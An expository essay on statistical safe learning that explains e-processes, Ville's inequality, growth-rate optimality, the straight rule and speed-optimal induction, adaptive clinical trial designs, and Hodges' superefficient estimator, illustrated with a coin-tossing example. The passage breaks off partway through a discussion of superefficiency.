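# Consistency and optimality of safe learning methods: how to show that a method learns fastest

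## What safe, consistent and fastest mean

A safe learning procedure is a method of learning from data that keeps a stated guarantee the whole time it runs. Statisticians want tests that stay trustworthy however often someone checks the results. Engineers and medical researchers want methods that find a good setting or dose without trying a dangerous one. Both groups often prove that a method eventually reaches the right answer. Proving that no other safe method reaches it sooner is much harder and requires exact definitions of safety, the right answer and speed.

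These procedures are adaptive, meaning each decision may depend on the data so far. The decision can be which dose to try next or which of several experiments to run. In the simplest case, it is only whether to stop or continue, which we can illustrate with a coin.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin repeatedly to find out whether it is fair. The *null* is the set of hypotheses that a test tries to reject, here only the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.5. The *alternative* is the set of hypotheses under which the test should reject, here only the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.6. Suppose the true probability is 0.6. These numbers come from Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025), a textbook on measuring evidence. Rejecting the null when it is true is a false rejection, and statisticians write α for the largest chance of a false rejection that they will accept,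 often 5%.

A *stopping time* is the number of observations at which a procedure stops, provided that the decision to stop uses only the observations already made. "Stop at the first run of five heads" and "stop after 280 tosses" both give stopping times. "Stop just before the first tail" does not, because following it requires knowing the next toss. A stopping time can be infinite, because the condition for stopping may never be met.

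### Two kinds of safety

A test is *error-safe* at level α if the probability of ever rejecting a true null is at most α, no matter when one looks at the data or stops collecting it. Clinical trials, for example, sometimes stop early. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, gives the usual reasons for checking results before the end: the treatment may work so well that continuing would be unethical, it may be harming people, or the trial may have no real prospect of an answer. If the treatment is useless and the organisers use an error-safe test at the 5% level, the chance that they ever announce a benefit is at most 5%, even if they can stop on any day they like.

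*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) uses "safe" in a similar sense. Its tests keep their guarantee against false rejections even when the decision to run another study depends on earlier results.

A procedure is *action-safe* if the actions it takes while learning satisfy a constraint, either always or with high probability. The guarantee covers only those actions, so the procedure's final conclusion may still be wrong. For example, a rule might adjust a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug from hour to hour to find the one that suits them best, and be required never to let the pressure fall below a set limit. If doctors already know which doses are too strong, the rule can simply exclude them. The problem is harder when nobody knows where the dangerous doses begin, because the obvious way to find out is to give a dangerous dose, which the constraint is meant to prevent.

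Neither kind of safety brings the other with it. A dosing rule can keep every patient within the limit and still settle on a poor dose. A trial with an error-safe test can give a harmful drug to hundreds of people before it stops. (Peter Grünwald also used "safe" in 2011 for estimators that still behave well when the statistical model is wrong, which is a separate subject.)

### Why an ordinary test fails when one keeps looking

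An ordinary test fixes the number of observations in advance. For the coin, Ramdas and Wang calculate that 280 tosses are enough to keep the chance of rejecting a fair coin and the chance of failing to reject the 0.6 coin at about 5% each. The test rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if at least 154 of the 280 tosses land heads. The guarantee on these error rates covers checking the result once, after toss 280.

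Now suppose that a researcher runs a 5% test after every toss and stops at the first significant result. At any toss chosen in advance, the chance of a false rejection is still about 5%. But the researcher stops at a toss because its result is extreme, and each extra test is another opportunity for a fair coin to look biased. The gap between heads and tails after n tosses of a fair coin is typically of order √n. The gap needed for significance also grows in proportion to √n, so the actual gap keeps coming close to this threshold and, with probability one, eventually crosses it.

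*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives figures for a trial that compares two equally good treatments and tests for a difference at the 5% level at regular intervals:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The calculation assumes a normally distributed response with known variance, though other kinds of response give broadly similar results.

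Statisticians have complained about this since the 1940s, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* by Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues. The paper quotes Anscombe, who in 1954 called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

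A p-value is the probability, under the null, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and it depends on what the experimenter planned to do. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a coin that lands heads twice, tails once, then heads five times. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row, it is 0.078. The result is significant at the 5% level only under the first plan, and someone who has only the data can't tell which p-value applies.

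### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

One remedy is to measure evidence by betting. If a coin is fair, nobody can expect to profit from even-money bets on it. So if a gambler grows rich from such bets, we have reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

Let the gambler start with one dollar and stake a fifth of the current wealth on heads before every toss. Heads multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and tails multiplies it by 0.8. After n tosses, H of them heads, the wealth is

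W_n = 1.2^H × 0.8^(n−H).

The two factors are also ratios of probabilities. A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the alternative as under the null, and a tail is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. The gambler's wealth is therefore the likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses, a quantity that statisticians have used for about a century.

If the coin is fair, the two factors average 1, so the expected wealth stays at one dollar after any fixed number of tosses. As long as the wealth can never go below zero, the expected wealth on leaving is also at most one dollar, whether the gambler leaves when ahead or stays in the hope of recovering losses. An *e-process* generalizes the gambler's wealth. It is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the null is true. When the null contains several hypotheses, Ramdas and colleagues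 describe the e-process as reporting the worst result from many games, one against each hypothesis, all played on the same data.

For the eight tosses above, the wealth is 1.2^7 × 0.8, or about 2.87. It is 2.87 under both plans.

To turn wealth into a decision one needs a threshold, and an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 supplies it. *Ville's inequality* states that, if the null is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The argument is short:

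- Let the gambler stop at the first moment when the wealth reaches 1/α, and play on for ever if it never does.
- Write p for the probability, under the null, that the wealth gets there at all.
- The expected wealth on stopping is then at least p × 1/α.
- That expected wealth cannot exceed 1, by the definition of an e-process. So p is at most α.

For α = 5% the threshold is 20, so rejecting when wealth reaches 20 is an error-safe test, and the researcher may check it after every toss. Ramdas and Wang show that every error-safe test comes from comparing some e-process with 1/α, though it may be a crude one that stays at 0 until the test rejects and then jumps to 1/α.

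The gambler's test needs more heads than the ordinary test to reject at toss 280, but it can stop earlier. With 154 heads in 280 tosses, the ordinary test rejects, while the gambler has lost money and holds about 96 cents. The gambler needs 162 heads to hold 20 dollars at that point. Ramdas and Wang simulated the sequential probability ratio test, a version of the gambler's test that Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. It rejects at 20 dollars and stops without rejecting at 5 cents. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it stopped after 139 tosses on average, about half of the 280.

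### Reaching the right answer

A procedure is *consistent* if it reaches the right answer in the limit, either always or with probability one. The exact definition depends on the task. *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) calls a prediction method consistent if its expected loss approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve, whatever distribution the data come from. An e-process is consistent against an alternative if, when that alternative is true, its wealth grows without bound with probability one.

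For a test that can only reject the null or continue, consistency is called *power one*, which means that if the alternative is true, the test eventually rejects with probability one. Darling and Robbins studied such tests in the 1960s. If the coin is fair, an error-safe test of this kind at the 5% level has at least a 95% chance of running forever, though the researcher can stop at any point.

Is the gambler's test consistent? To find out, take logarithms, so that the factors add up instead of multiplying. A head adds ln 1.2, which is about 0.1823, to the log of the wealth. A tail adds ln 0.8, which is about −0.2231. With the true coin, heads come up 60% of the time, so the average change per toss is

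0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8
= 0.6 × 0.1823 + 0.4 × (−0.2231)
= 0.1094 − 0.0893
≈ 0.0201.

This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, of the true coin from the fair one. In general, the KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation in favour of the true distribution over another. If the true distribution gives outcome x the probability q(x) and the other gives it p(x), the formula is

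KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible outcomes. The unit is the *nat*, which simply records that the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The divergence measures how much evidence one observation yields on average, and 0.0201 nats is small. A single toss raises or lowers the log of the wealth by around ten times that amount, so over a short run chance has more effect than the trend. A more lopsided coin takes fewer tosses to detect. One that lands heads 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.368 nats from the fair coin, 18 times as large. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. If the coin is fair, the gambler's log wealth falls by about 0.0204 per toss on average, slightly more than 0.0201.

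The *growth rate* of an e-process is the limit of its logarithm divided by the number of observations. By the law of large numbers, the average change in the logarithm of the gambler's wealth per toss converges to its expected value, so the growth rate against the true coin is 0.0201 with probability one. This means the wealth typically grows by about 2% per toss. Because the rate is positive, the wealth eventually passes 20 and every other threshold, and the test has power one. An e-process can be consistent even when its growth rate is zero, as Ramdas and Wang point out, if its wealth grows without limit but more slowly than any exponential.

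### Three separate claims

A proof that a procedure is safe doesn't show that it works, and showing that it is the procedure to use takes a further proof. Changing the size of the gambler's stake is enough to make some of these claims true and others false.

A gambler who stakes half of the current wealth on heads at every toss still makes fair bets under the null, so rejecting at 20 is still error-safe. But with the true coin the growth rate is 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, about −0.034. The average wealth rises by 10% a toss, but only because of a few very lucky runs. With probability one the wealth tends to zero, even though the gambler is right about the direction of the bias, so this test is safe but not consistent.

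Another gambler stakes 1% each time. This test is also error-safe. Its growth rate is about 0.00195, which is positive, so the test has power one and is both safe and consistent. But it is slow, because its evidence builds at roughly a tenth of the rate it would with a stake of one fifth.

A procedure is *fastest* if no other procedure with the same safety guarantee reaches the right answer sooner, by some stated measure of time. We cannot prove this by studying the procedure alone, because the claim covers every other safe procedure, including those nobody has thought of yet. Ramdas and Wang prove such a result for the coin. When heads has probability 0.6, no e-process against the fair coin has a growth rate above 0.0201. The same number determines a lower bound on the average number of tosses an error-safe test needs.

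The impatient researcher who tests after every toss at the 5% level also has power one, and will usually reject the 0.6 coin earlier than any of these gamblers. This is not a counterexample, because the researcher will also reject a fair coin.

When the guarantee concerns actions, safety also doesn't imply consistency, and neither implies that a method is the fastest. A dosing rule that gives every patient no drug may well be action-safe, but it will never find the best dose. A rule that raises the dose in tiny steps may find it, but only after undertreating the patient for many hours. To show that a rule is the fastest, one must show that no other rule could have raised the dose sooner without risking exceeding the limit.

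## Why convergence to the right answer does not show speed

Consistency describes what happens in the limit, which doesn't depend on what happens during any finite number of observations. Suppose the gambler who stakes a fifth of the current wealth on heads sits out the first million tosses. The wealth stays at one dollar until the betting starts, then grows as before. Sitting out is a fair bet under the null, so rejecting at 20 dollars is still error-safe, and the test still has power one. Rejecting the fair coin requires the log of the wealth to rise from 0 to ln 20, or about 3.0. At 0.0201 a toss, this takes about 150 tosses if the gambler bets from the start, and about 1,000,150 if the gambler sits out the first million.

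This delay doesn't change the growth rate either, because a million tosses make no difference to an average over infinitely many, but a delay that keeps growing does lower it. Suppose the gambler bets only on tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The 150th bet then comes at toss 22,500, and the growth rate is zero, although the wealth still passes every threshold with probability one. If the gambler bets only on tosses 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the 150th bet comes at toss 10^149, yet the test is still error-safe and has power one.

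We can make any safe and consistent test much slower by spacing out its bets as widely as we like, and it will still be safe and consistent. A proof of consistency shows that a method eventually reaches the right answer, but it puts no limit on how long that takes, so it can't rank consistent methods by speed.

### Reichenbach's straight rule

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to justify induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we cannot prove that nature will stay regular without assuming it. Hans Reichenbach accepted this in the 1930s and 1940s, but tried to show that one inductive rule is still worth using. His *straight rule* estimates the long-run frequency of an outcome by its frequency so far. After six heads in ten tosses, the estimate for heads is 0.6.

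The straight rule uses the frequency observed so far as its estimate, so if the observed frequency approaches a limit, the estimates do too. If there is no limit, no rule can find one. Sterkenburg (2018) describes this as an argument that induction is optimal, in the sense that it is guaranteed to succeed if any method is. Optimality in this sense does not depend on speed, so a rule that succeeds after a billion observations qualifies as well as one that succeeds after ten.

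Infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. One family adds imaginary observations to the real ones, so that after m heads in n tosses the estimate is

(m + a) / (n + a + b),

where a and b are fixed numbers that are not negative. The straight rule has a = b = 0. Laplace's rule of succession, from the late eighteenth century, has a = b = 1. After three heads in three tosses, the straight rule gives 1 and Laplace's rule gives 0.8. With a = 0 and b = 1,000,000, even a thousand heads in a thousand tosses give an estimate of about 0.001. All these rules converge to the same limit on every sequence that has one.

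Rival rules can converge without being sensible. *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence* (Nielsen and Wofsey, 2022) gives a short proof that convergence places no constraint on a rule's estimates in the short run. A rule can assign any estimates between 0 and 1 to a finite list of possible data sets and use the straight rule for all other data. It still converges, because the arbitrary estimates end after finitely many observations.

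In *On vindicating induction* (1963), Wesley Salmon tried to remove the rivals by adding two requirements to convergence. The *normalizing conditions* require that estimates for a complete set of exclusive categories are never negative and add up to 1. *Linguistic invariance* requires that an estimate does not depend on the language used to describe the data.

Laplace's rule fails the second requirement because its estimates depend on the vocabulary used to describe the same data. Suppose six of ten balls drawn from an urn are red. With the categories red and not red, the rule adds one imaginary ball to each and estimates the frequency of red at 7/12, or about 0.58. If we divide the other balls into blue and green, the rule adds three imaginary balls in total, and the estimate falls to 7/13, or about 0.54. The straight rule gives 0.6 in both cases.

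The straight rule can contradict itself too. Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the straight rule puts the long-run frequencies of green emeralds and of grue emeralds both at 1. These estimates can't both be right, because a grue emerald not examined before the date has to be blue. Salmon responded by restricting the predicates to which the rule applies. But then the estimates depend on a choice of language after all, and the restriction needs its own justification.

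A plainly wasteful rule also meets both of Salmon's requirements. It estimates the long-run frequency from the more recent half of the observations and ignores the rest. Its estimates add up to 1 in any vocabulary, and they converge whenever the straight rule's do. Salmon considered only rules that work from the overall observed frequency, which excludes this one, but neither convergence nor linguistic invariance justifies that restriction.

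In 1994 Cory Juhl proposed requiring speed directly. For a given margin of error and a sequence of outcomes that has a limiting frequency, one rule *beats* another if it comes within the margin for good while the other is still outside it. A rule is *faster* than another if it beats the other for some sequence and margin and the other never beats it. A convergent rule is *speed-optimal* if no convergent rule is faster. Juhl proved that the straight rule is speed-optimal and that uncountably many convergent rules are not.

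Speed-optimality does constrain estimates in the short run. Nielsen and Wofsey prove that a finite set of estimates can belong to a speed-optimal rule exactly when each estimate lies between the lowest and highest of the estimates that could come next, a condition they call *dynamic coherence*. In one of their examples, a rule estimates the frequency of heads as 0 after a single tail, then as 0.5 after the second toss, whatever its result. This rule is not speed-optimal, because moving to 0.5 one toss earlier can only help.

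But the constraint is weak. Juhl also showed that a convergent rule is speed-optimal if an extra head never lowers its estimate and an extra tail never raises it. For example, a rule could answer 0.5 for the first million tosses and then apply the straight rule to the later tosses only. This rule converges and meets Juhl's condition, so it is speed-optimal even though it ignores the first million tosses.

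This is because some sequences favour the rule. If a million tails come first and only heads follow, this rule is right at the next toss, while the straight rule needs nine million heads before its estimate reaches 0.9. The straight rule does better on other sequences, so neither is faster than the other. Nielsen and Wofsey point out that there is no fastest rule, for the same reason. Juhl's comparison attaches no probabilities to sequences, so it counts a freak sequence as much as an ordinary one.

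### A slow process made of optimal tests

Speed is easier to define with probabilities, but a method can still easily be slow. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, analyse a procedure that is extremely slow even though each of its components is as fast as possible.

We can run infinitely many error-safe tests on the same data, the k-th at level 2^−k, and count how many have rejected so far. For the coin, we let the k-th test reject when the likelihood ratio reaches 2^k. When k is large, no error-safe test at that level can do noticeably better.

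The count is a valid e-process. If the null is true, the k-th test has a probability of at most 2^−k of ever rejecting. The expected number of tests that ever reject is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and the count at any stopping time cannot exceed the number that ever reject. The count is also consistent. If the alternative is true, each test eventually rejects, so the count tends to infinity.

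Its growth rate is nevertheless zero, because the count of rejections grows only in proportion to the number of tosses. With the 0.6 coin, the log of the likelihood ratio rises by about 0.0201 a toss and has to reach k ln 2 for the k-th test to reject, which takes about 34.4 × k tosses. After 3,440 tosses, the count is about 100, while the likelihood ratio, which grows exponentially, is about 2^100, a number with 31 digits.

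This is because each rejection adds 1 to the count, however strict the test. A rejection by the hundredth test, which requires overwhelming evidence, counts the same as a rejection by the first, which may reject a fair coin half the time.

Anyone who uses the count as a test pays for this in tosses. The count comes from a 2023 paper by Ruf, Larsson, Koolen and Ramdas, and Ram and Ramdas repair it by changing only how much each rejection adds. In place of 1, the k-th test contributes

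w_k = (6/π²) × 2^k / k².

The reweighted sum is still valid. Under the null, the k-th test contributes at most w_k × 2^−k on average, which is (6/π²)/k², and these amounts add up to exactly 1. After 3,440 tosses with the 0.6 coin, the reweighted sum is about 2^87. This is still less than the likelihood ratio, but the factor k² matters less and less in relative terms, so the growth rate is the full 0.0201.

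Here is roughly how many tosses of the 0.6 coin each process needs to reach 1/α, if the evidence accumulates at its average rate:

| Level α | Likelihood ratio | Plain count | Reweighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 690 | 380 |
| 1% | 230 | 3,440 | 480 |
| 0.1% | 340 | 34,400 | 620 |
| One in a million | 690 | 34 million | 1,030 |

All three columns describe error-safe tests with power one. The waiting time is proportional to 1/α for the count and eventually proportional to ln(1/α) for the other two. The reweighted sum is log-optimal for this coin, yet at the 5% level it takes two and a half times as long as the likelihood ratio. Log-optimality also describes behavior in the limit, so its advantage may appear only after many observations.

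Ram and Ramdas call processes of this kind *WAIT* e-processes, short for weighted aggregates of indicators of stopping times. In general, the k-th test has level α_k and adds a weight w_k when it rejects. The process is valid if the products w_k α_k sum to at most 1, so a larger product for one test leaves less for the others.

Let W(x) be the total weight of the tests with ln(1/α_k) ≤ x. Suppose that, under the alternative, the k-th test's stopping time divided by ln(1/α_k) tends to 1/I with probability one (for the coin, I = 0.0201). Then the tests that have rejected by toss t are roughly those with ln(1/α_k) ≤ tI, so the process is roughly W(tI). If W(x) grows like e^(ρx), the growth rate of the process is ρI.

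The budget also shows why ρ can't be greater than 1. A test with ln(1/α_k) at most x has level at least e^−x, so each unit of weight on it uses at least e^−x of the budget. The total weight on such tests is therefore at most e^x.

When every weight is 1, only the choice of levels matters. Ram and Ramdas work out four schedules, with each level multiplied by a constant where that is necessary to stay within the budget:

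| Level of the k-th test, α_k | Valid? | ln(1/α_k), apart from a constant | Growth rate of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−k | Yes | k ln 2 | 0 |
| k^−(1+ε) | Yes, for ε > 0 | (1+ε) ln k | I/(1+ε) |
| 1/[k (ln k)^p] | Yes, for p > 1 | ln k + p ln ln k | I |
| 1/[k ln k (ln ln k)²] | Yes | ln k + ln ln k + 2 ln ln ln k | I |

The first schedule fails because only about x/ln 2 of its tests have ln(1/α_k) below x, while the budget would allow a weight close to e^x. With levels proportional to k^−1.5, the count grows at two thirds of the full exponential rate, and with k^−1.1 it grows at ten elevenths. Levels proportional to 1/k would be ideal, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so multiplying them by a constant cannot bring them within the budget. The levels in the last two schedules fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite.

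The authors checked these rates on simulated normal data with I = 0.5, using 20,000 runs of up to 2,500 observations. The estimated rates followed the predicted order. The schedules with the full rate differed in how soon they came near it, which the theorem does not determine.

Another simulation delayed every test by a constant factor, such as 1.5 or 2. The tests remained error-safe and consistent, but the growth rate of the reweighted sum fell by the same factor. So good weights preserve the speed of the tests but can't make up for slow ones. The theorem also requires the tests to be fast on almost every run, not just on average.

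### Adaptive clinical trials

Medical statisticians have long argued about a method for trials whose sample size can change partway through. The method is valid, but others can outperform it. *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation* (Jennison, 2024) reports that trials can cost as much as €10,000 to €50,000 per patient, so a wasteful test can cost millions and delay a useful treatment.

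A *group sequential test* checks the results at a few planned points and uses stricter thresholds than an ordinary test, so that the chance of a false rejection across all the checks is at most α. This guarantee is narrower than error-safety because it covers only the planned checks. In this dispute, an *adaptive design* also lets the organisers change the number of patients after seeing the difference between the treatments so far. For example, they can recruit more patients if the halfway result is encouraging but unclear.

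Changing the size in response to the data ordinarily raises the chance of a false rejection. In the 1990s several statisticians found ways to prevent this. One is to fix each stage's weight in advance. For example, the organisers might plan to treat 100 patients and then another 100, with equal weight for the two stages. They convert the result of each stage to a standard score, which has a standard normal distribution if the treatment does nothing, however many patients the stage contains. Then they add the two scores and divide by √2. The combined score also has a standard normal distribution if the treatment does nothing, so the usual threshold remains valid whatever size the organisers choose for the second stage.

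Suppose they extend the second stage to 300 patients. Those 300 together count only as much as the first 100. If the treatment works, the combined score is on average no higher than 373 equally weighted patients would give. The trial has treated 400, so the weighting has wasted the equivalent of 27 patients. The method is still valid, and with enough patients it will detect any real benefit.

Tsiatis and Mehta (2003), in *On the inefficiency of the adaptive design for monitoring clinical trials*, argued that standard group sequential tests can improve uniformly on such designs. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which applies when the sample size is fixed and the null and the alternative each contain one hypothesis. Among tests with the same chance of a false rejection, one that rejects when the likelihood ratio is high enough then has the best chance of detecting the alternative.

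Tsiatis and Mehta generalised the lemma to repeated looks at the results. For any adaptive design whose rule for changing the sample size is fixed in advance, a group sequential test can use the likelihood ratio at each sample size where the design could stop. With suitable thresholds, this test has the same chance of a false rejection as the adaptive design and is at least as likely to reach the right conclusion by each look.

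Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull had independently reached a similar view. *Efficient adaptive designs with mid-course sample size adjustment in clinical trials* (2011) reports that they wrote down a general form of the adaptive methods and found these methods considerably worse than group sequential tests. It also gives Tsiatis and Mehta's reason, that the adjusted scores are not *sufficient statistics*. A sufficient statistic keeps all the information in the data about the hypotheses. The weighted score leaves some of this out, because the same 400 outcomes can give a different score if more of the successes fall in the first stage.

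*Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistics and Uncertainty Adjustments in Efficient Adaptive Design* (2011) notes that the argument compares a single null hypothesis with a single alternative, so it assumes one particular size of benefit. Organisers often want to adapt because they don't know how large the benefit is. The argument also counts patients but ignores the work that each look at the data takes in a real trial. An adaptive design with two looks might be able to stop anywhere between 200 and 400 patients. To be sure of matching it at every sample size, the group sequential test may need a look at the data after each patient in that range.

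The argument also doesn't show that adapting is wasteful in itself. *Efficient adaptive designs* notes that an adaptive trial can keep an efficient likelihood ratio statistic if the statisticians work out how the adaptation changes its distribution, which is no longer normal. A group sequential test is an adaptive design that never changes its plan, so with the same number of looks, the best adaptive design is at least as good as the best group sequential one. Jennison and Turnbull later calculated the best designs of both kinds and found that adapting gained little. *Issues in the use of adaptive clinical trial designs* (2006) is more critical of the methods then in use and concludes that adaptation almost always reduces efficiency.

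The case for adapting is stronger when the reason comes from outside the trial. For example, another study may report halfway through that a smaller benefit than expected would still be worth having. With fixed weights, the organisers can then enlarge the second stage and keep their guarantee, even though nobody planned the change. Tsiatis and Mehta's result doesn't cover this situation, because constructing their rival test requires knowing the rule for changing the size before the trial starts.

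Cyrus Mehta himself later defended adaptive designs, with Nitin Patel and others. Mehta and Patel founded Cytel, which sells software for designing trials, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Cytel's *Adaptive SSR*, a blog post that draws on a summary by Mehta, concedes that an adaptive design may lose a little power when judged before the trial begins, but argues that sponsors care about when they have to commit their money. For a group sequential trial of up to 400 patients, at €30,000 each, a sponsor must be ready to spend €12 million before seeing any results. An adaptive trial can start with a budget for 200 patients and ask for the other €6 million only if the early results are promising. A small company may prefer that even if it expects to treat more patients on average.

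## What a claim to be fastest has to specify

The gambler who stakes a fifth of the current wealth has the highest possible growth rate with the 0.6 coin. This claim compares the gambler with all the e-processes against the fair coin, and it measures speed by the growth rate. It concerns one *environment*, or source of data, the 0.6 coin. The growth rate is a limit, so a delay of any finite length at the start doesn't change it.

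Every optimality claim has four parts: the rivals, the measure of speed, the environments and the degree of exactness. Changing one of them can change which method wins. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best stake is four fifths of the gambler's wealth, which gives a growth rate of 0.368. If the coin lands heads only 60% of the time, the same stake gives a growth rate of about −0.29 and ruins the gambler. A claim that leaves one of the four parts unspecified is often false, or else true of so many methods that it doesn't help us choose between them.

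### The most powerful test

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, fully specifies its claim. The only environment is the single hypothesis in the alternative, and the rivals are all tests with the same fixed sample size and at most the same chance of a false rejection. The measure is *power*, the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true. The likelihood ratio test has the highest power among these tests, and the result is exact.

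To see why, let p(x) be the probability of the data x under the null and q(x) its probability under the alternative. Rejecting on x adds p(x) to the chance of a false rejection and q(x) to the power. Within the allowed chance of a false rejection, a test therefore gains the most power by rejecting on the data with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x). Let test A reject whenever q(x) is at least c times p(x), and let B be any rival test.

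- On data where only A rejects, q(x) is at least c × p(x).
- On data where only B rejects, q(x) is less than c × p(x).
- The power of A minus the power of B is therefore at least c times the difference between their chances of a false rejection.
- B has no larger a chance of a false rejection than A, so this difference is not negative, and A is at least as powerful.

Most real alternatives contain many hypotheses. A test is *uniformly most powerful* if it is the most powerful test against each of them. Such a test exists for coins biased towards heads. The likelihood ratio rises with the number of heads whatever the size of the bias, so rejecting at 154 or more heads in 280 tosses is the most powerful test against all these coins.

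If the coin might be biased either way, no test is best against every alternative. These three tests of 280 tosses each have a chance of about 5% of rejecting a fair coin:

| Rejects when the number of heads is | Power if heads has probability 0.6 | Power if heads has probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 154 or more | 96% | Nearly 0 |
| 126 or fewer | Nearly 0 | 96% |
| 157 or more, or 123 or fewer | 92% | 92% |

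A uniformly most powerful test would need 96% in both columns. But to reach 96% against the 0.6 coin, a test has to use its entire allowed false positive rate on high numbers of heads, so it can't also reject on the low numbers that indicate a 0.4 coin.

Statisticians recover a best test by comparing fewer tests, such as only the unbiased ones. A test is *unbiased* if it is at least as likely to reject under every alternative as under the null. The test that rejects at 154 or more heads is not unbiased, because it rejects 5% of the time when the coin is fair and almost never when the probability of heads is 0.4. The two-sided test in the last row is uniformly most powerful among unbiased tests. An unbiased test has its lowest power when the coin is fair, so its power curve must be flat there. The most powerful test that meets both this constraint and the 5% limit on false rejections rejects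 when the number of heads is either very low or very high.

Unbiasedness is a reasonable requirement for a test when the coin could favour either side. It is a poor reason to give up about four percentage points of power when we know that any bias in the coin favours heads. *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* (Vovk, 2009) quotes the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz's general objection to excluding rivals, which is that anyone can be the chess champion of their town if the better players are declared ineligible.

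### Hodges' estimator

Wolfowitz was writing about a dispute over estimation. Suppose we take n independent measurements, each normally distributed with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and want to estimate θ. The obvious estimate is the sample mean. Its mean squared error is 1/n for every θ, and its standard error is 1/√n. If we score each estimator by n times its mean squared error, the sample mean scores 1, and lower scores are better.

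In the 1920s, R. A. Fisher proposed that in large samples no estimator can have a score below 1/I(θ). I(θ) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with θ, and it equals 1 in this problem. The lecture notes *Lower Bounds for Estimation* prove this bound for unbiased estimators, which are those whose average equals the true value at every θ. The sample mean is therefore the best unbiased estimator at every sample size. Fisher's proposal also covered biased estimators, for which it is false.

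Harold Hotelling raised the problem in a letter to Fisher in 1930. A rule that ignores the data and always estimates θ as 0 makes no error if θ is 0, but is useless otherwise. In 1951 Joseph Hodges found a consistent version of this rule. It estimates θ as 0 if the sample mean lies within n^(−1/4) of 0, and as the sample mean otherwise.

The cutoff n^(−1/4) shrinks as n grows, but more slowly than the standard error. If θ is 0, the sample mean almost always falls inside the cutoff, and the rule's answer is exactly right. If θ is anything else, the cutoff eventually becomes smaller than the distance from θ to 0, and the rule then almost always gives the sample mean. So Hodges' score tends to 0 at θ = 0 and to 1 at every other fixed θ. Judged by these limits, the rule is never worse than the sample mean and is infinitely better at θ = 0.

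At any actual sample size the scores look different:

| True mean θ | Hodges' score, n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst θ for that n | 5.6 | 69 | 860 |

When θ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01, so the rule almost always returns 0. Its squared error is then 0.0025, which is 25 times that of the sample mean. With a million measurements, the cutoff falls to about 0.03 and the rule does about as well as the sample mean at θ = 0.05, but at θ = 0.01 its squared error is a hundred times larger. The score in each row eventually levels off, but the worst score in each column grows without limit as n increases.

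Beran (1995), in *The Role of Hajek's Convolution Theorem in Statistical Theory*, treats a more general rule, which multiplies a small sample mean by a fixed number b instead of replacing it with 0. Suppose that θ lies h standard errors from 0. From the limiting distribution in the paper, the score tends to

(1 − b)² h² + b².

This is below 1 only when h² is less than (1 + b)/(1 − b). With b = 0, which is the rule in the table, the rule helps only if θ lies within one standard error of 0. With b = 1/2, it helps only if θ lies within about 1.7 standard errors of 0.

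### Three answers to Hodges

One response was to exclude estimators like Hodges', and Jaroslav Hájek found a mild condition that does so. An estimator is *regular* at a value θ₀ if its error, multiplied by √n, has the same limiting distribution when the truth is θ₀ as when the truth lies any fixed number of standard errors away. Hodges' estimator isn't regular at 0, because when θ is h standard errors from 0, the estimate is 0 and the scaled error is −h, which changes with h.

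Hájek's *convolution theorem* of 1970 states that, in the limit, the scaled error of a regular estimator is the sum of two independent parts. One is normal with mean zero and variance 1/I(θ₀), and the other depends on the estimator. Because the parts are independent, the second cannot reduce the variance, so no regular estimator has a limiting variance below Fisher's bound.

Lucien Le Cam allowed more estimators into the comparison and asked how often they could beat Fisher's bound. The points where an estimator does so are its points of *superefficiency*. Le Cam announced in 1952 that these points always have total length zero, so a value of θ drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being one. The proof in his dissertation was wrong, as Wolfowitz noticed, but Le Cam and Raghu Raj Bahadur later supplied correct ones. Vovk shows that an estimator a computer can calculate is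 superefficient only at numbers a computer can calculate, of which there are only countably many.

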